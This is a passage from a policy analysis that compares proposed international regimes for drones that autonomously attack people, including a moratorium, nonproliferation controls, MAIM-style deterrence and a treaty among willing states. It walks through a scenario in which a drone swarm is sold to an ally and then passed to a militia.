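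| Moratorium with measures against spread | All members, for five years at a time | Developing, deploying, transferring and using weapons that attack people on foot | Declared inventories, records of attacks, customer checks | Members for a time, and suspicious buyers | Time to study the weapons, easier access to civilian AI |
| Nonproliferation first | Suppliers, would-be buyers and armed groups | Copying and publishing software, selling advanced hardware, financing | Export licensing, police and banks | States without their own industry, and armed groups | Suppliers keep their weapons, and others face fewer armed neighbours |
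| Sabotage and denial | Rival powers through threats, others through denial | Bids for dominance with the most advanced AI | Mainly spying | Rogue actors, and states refused chips | Fear of attack, and a common fear of terrorists |
| Treaty among willing states | Members only | Use, production, stockpiling and transfer | Annual reports and fact-finding missions | Members, by their own choice | No veto by the major powers, and moral pressure on them |

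The proposals that would restrict the major powers most need those powers' consent, which they have so far refused to give. MAIM does not need their consent, but it does not limit their drones. A nonproliferation regime and a treaty among willing states could start without a policy change by the United States, Russia or China, though the nonproliferation regime would still need those three governments to restrain their own exporters.

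### A swarm that passes from a major power to a militia

Suppose a major power develops a swarm of cheap drones that find and attack people. It sells 1,000 of them to an ally, which gives 100 to a militia fighting across its border. The militia would then have enough drones for four attacks as large as the one on Gao airport.

If the major power had accepted the ICRC's ban or the moratorium, it would break its promise by developing the swarm. This would be hard to prove. The power could say that the drones attack only vehicles, or that they hunt particular people an officer has chosen, which the moratorium allows. It might also argue, using the CCW chair's explanation, that its officers always send the swarm against a specific formation. Sealed records of attacks could test that claim, but none would exist until someone had used the drones. The other three designs would not affect the swarm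 at this stage. A nonproliferation regime lets the power arm itself, a treaty among willing states doesn't bind it, and a rival following MAIM would be very unlikely to attack a data centre over a model that fits on a gaming computer.

The sale is easier for outsiders to notice. The moratorium would forbid it outright, while the ICRC's proposed clause would not, though an ally that had accepted the same ban could not lawfully use the drones. Under a nonproliferation regime, the seller would need to license the hardware and protect the software from copying. But the officials who issue the licence work for the government that wants the sale, and the United States has already loosened its drone export rules to benefit friendly buyers. MAIM's denial measures target rogue actors, and the seller would not count its own ally as one.

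A treaty among willing states could discourage the sale if the ally belonged to it, because buying the swarm would be a breach that voters, courts and other members could hold against the ally's government. The treaty might still let the ally fight beside the major power, as the cluster munitions treaty lets its members cooperate with armies that use those weapons. But Ukraine's acceptance of American mines suggests that an ally fighting for its survival would take the drones anyway.

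Most of the designs would condemn the transfer to the militia, but their remedies differ. A nonproliferation regime would make the smugglers and financiers criminals, which helps if they travel or bank in a country that enforces the law. The ally's officials would still be safe from prosecution at home. A treaty modelled on the landmine ban would forbid the ally to pass the drones on, and other members could ask for a fact-finding mission. The CCW experts' text seems to offer the least because it no longer has a clause on transfer, although the militia would still have to obey the laws of war.

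The 2019 roadmap has the most practical answer, which is to make operators identify themselves to the weapon. A militia that received 100 drones without the right credentials could not launch them. But the ally could supply the credentials too, and then only the major power could disable the drones, provided it found out about the transfer and cared enough to embarrass an ally.

Once the militia has a working drone, it could try to copy the model weights onto hobby drones. If it succeeded, the roadmap's customer checks would be the main remaining obstacle, and they would probably catch only a large order for airframes.
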